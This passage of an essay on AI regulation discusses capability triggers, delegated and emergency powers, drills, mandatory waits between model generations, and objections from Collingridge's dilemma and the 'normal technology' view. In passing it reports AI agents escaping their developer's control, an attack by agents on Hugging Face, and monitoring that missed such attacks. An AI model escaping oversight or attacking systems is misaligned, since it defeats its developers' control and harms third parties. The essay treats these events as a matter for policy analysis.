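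People can also disagree about whether the trigger has been reached. Brinsa reports that when Anthropic denied in August that AI had doubled the speed of its research, its private central estimate was just below 2. METR measured something slightly different, and its confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2. If a legal duty had started at a factor of 2, Anthropic and its regulator could have spent months in court over whether it applied. To prevent this, the law could apply the strict rule unless the developer showed that it was below the trigger. It could also set levels for several cruder measures, such as the share of experiments that AI runs, and start the rule when any of those levels was reached.

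#### Delegated powers

An agency can change a rule faster than a legislature, if the law gives it the power to do so. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out chips and earlier experiments, but it was low enough to make the bill's threshold look obsolete. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another law to change the threshold.

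The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold, but not the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. If regulating models was a mistake, correcting it will take new legislation.

Some revisions can happen automatically, without an official. If the compute required for a given ability halves every year, a law could also halve its threshold every year unless the agency objects, so inaction would make the rule stricter instead of weaker.

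Delegation weakens democratic accountability, because voters can't remove the officials who make the decisions. American courts have also become less willing to let agencies settle questions of great economic importance without clear instructions from Congress. Winter and Bullock consider some loss of accountability worthwhile if elected politicians supervise the agency and limit what it can change.

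#### Emergency powers and expiry dates

Emergency powers could stop a failure before it became a disaster. Hadfield proposes creating such powers through a national register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks to the government. Businesses could buy access only to registered models and would pay a penalty if they didn't check a model's registration. The government could then halt a model's commercial use within hours by suspending its registration, even if the developer was abroad.

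The off-switch would work much less well inside the developer's own laboratory, where OpenAI lost control of its agents, so the government would also need the power to order a company to shut down its internal systems.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their plan. They point to a dispute in which the US Department of War (the Pentagon) appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But they concede that in a real emergency, a government might need to do what the department threatened, such as forcing a company to change a model.

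Governments tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the declaration more than forty years later.

The usual remedy is an expiry date, but this often fails. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date can also remove a rule that people still need. Congress let a programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists expire in July 2023, although nobody had shown that the plants were safe. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 sites.

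The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested a stronger safeguard in 2004. Legislators would have to renew emergency powers every two months, with the required vote rising each time from a simple majority to 60, 70 and finally 80 percent. This would make it very hard to keep the powers for political convenience. But if a dangerous model remained a threat for a year, just over a fifth of legislators could end the response by blocking renewal.

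For AI, it makes sense to put an expiry date on each order but make the power to issue orders permanent. An order to halt a model could lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it, while the agency kept the power to halt other models. A safety duty shouldn't lapse because legislators are too busy to renew it, so it could stay in force until they voted to change it, with a review every year.

#### Drills

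Drills let officials make mistakes when little harm can result. A regulator could call Halden at 3 a.m., say that its agents had escaped, and measure how long the company took to find and stop every copy. It could also test whether anyone at the agency could sign an emergency order on a Sunday. A drill might have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring could miss an attack by its own agents.

A drill helps only if someone fixes the problems it reveals. Between January and August 2019, the US government rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic from China in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and the country was short of protective equipment. Both problems remained when Covid arrived a few months later. A law could require developers and agencies to correct each fault by a deadline and then repeat the drill.

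#### A wait between model generations

The wait that Amodei proposed in November would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. During the wait, developers couldn't use a much stronger model to improve future frontier models, but they could use it for other work, including safety research.

Suppose the next generation of models takes six months to build, and AI speeds up research so much that each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, a developer would build the sixth generation in about six days. In the table, work on each generation starts only after a wait.

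| Wait | Time to build six generations | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | No limit |
| 14 days | 15 months | 26 |
| 60 days | 24 months | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 months | 4 |

The wait becomes more important as research speeds up. It increases the time for the first generation by only 50%, but it prevents the last few from arriving within weeks of each other. Regulators would have at least three months to study each model before anyone used it to build the next.

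The real delay would probably be shorter than in the table, because a developer could keep doing research with its previous model during the wait. It could also divide one large improvement into many small ones, so that no single one made the model "significantly" more capable. Inspectors would have to know what thousands of AI agents inside the company were working on, which is hard to check unless evaluators can read its internal records. Ninety days is far too short to pass a law, so the wait is useful mainly to an agency that can already order a longer one.

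Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it called an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company said this had let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by a 14-day wait for each generation of AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposed that six more generations would bring AI beyond human control, in which case the waits would delay this by 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

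Whether one company's restraint would help depends on how far ahead it is. If Anthropic waited 90 days and a rival of equal ability didn't, the rival would pull ahead. That is a good reason to require the wait by law, but a poor excuse for choosing 14 days without explaining why 30 would be too long. Scientific American reported similar doubts about Anthropic's earlier suggestion of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't believe it was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's training delay since then is some evidence against him, because the company lost time in a close race.

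### The objection from ignorance

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

People often use the dilemma to argue against early rules. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it for digital tape recorders, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. Amodei thinks laws passed in 2023 or 2024 could have burdened developers with pointless requirements and missed the most serious risks. Rules also tend to stay in place, because companies, officials and courts get used to them.

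The one-chance argument makes the dilemma worse, but it doesn't favour waiting. Suppose legislators who act now have a 50 percent chance of writing a good rule. If they wait, they will know more and have an 80 percent chance, but there will be no time for a second attempt. If they act now and fail, society has a 90 percent chance of surviving, in which case they can try again with the better knowledge. Acting early therefore gives them a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 86 percent, chance of success, compared with 80 percent if they wait.

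Waiting can be better if a bad rule is hard to replace. If the first law created so much confusion and vested interest that the second attempt had only a 50 percent chance, the total chance of success would fall to 72.5 percent. In this example, acting early is worthwhile as long as the second attempt has at least a two-thirds chance of working. An early rule should therefore be easy to amend, even if that makes it less predictable for companies.

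Collingridge came to a similar conclusion. He didn't think people could escape the dilemma by forecasting better, so he recommended decisions that would be easy to reverse if they proved wrong. A reporting duty meets this standard well, since a legislature would lose little by repealing it, while publishing the weights of a dangerous model doesn't meet it at all.

### The objection that AI will spread slowly

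Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and banks adopt AI cautiously because mistakes can have serious consequences, for which they are responsible under existing law.

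If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI's effects will appear over decades, and governments can correct their rules as they did for aircraft. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system is dangerous only if people give it the means to do harm, and that companies have good reasons to keep control. They favour *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from many kinds of accident. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting AI to a few licensed companies, could concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

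Their history of electricity is sound, and it is good evidence against predictions that AI will transform the whole economy within a year. It is less reassuring about the laboratories, because frontier developers adopt their own models immediately. In six months, the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost none to a quarter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that had barely reached customers, if at all. Slow adoption by hospitals does not slow an agent that escapes from its developer. Hadfield also doubts that AI is a normal technology, because she expects it to disrupt the methods governments use to regulate everything else.

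Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the attack did little damage, that the victim noticed it, and that better security would stop the next one. That fairly describes what happened in 2026. The disagreement is about whether the same will be true of a model much better at hacking than the people defending against it, and the evidence so far can't settle that.

Many of the preparations make sense on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor also support measures that help governments learn about AI, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Drills and better security would make society more resilient whether AI advances in months or decades. The 90-day wait between generations is harder to agree on, because it delays useful products and prevents little harm if AI is a normal technology, but might be the only chance to correct a bad rule if it isn't.
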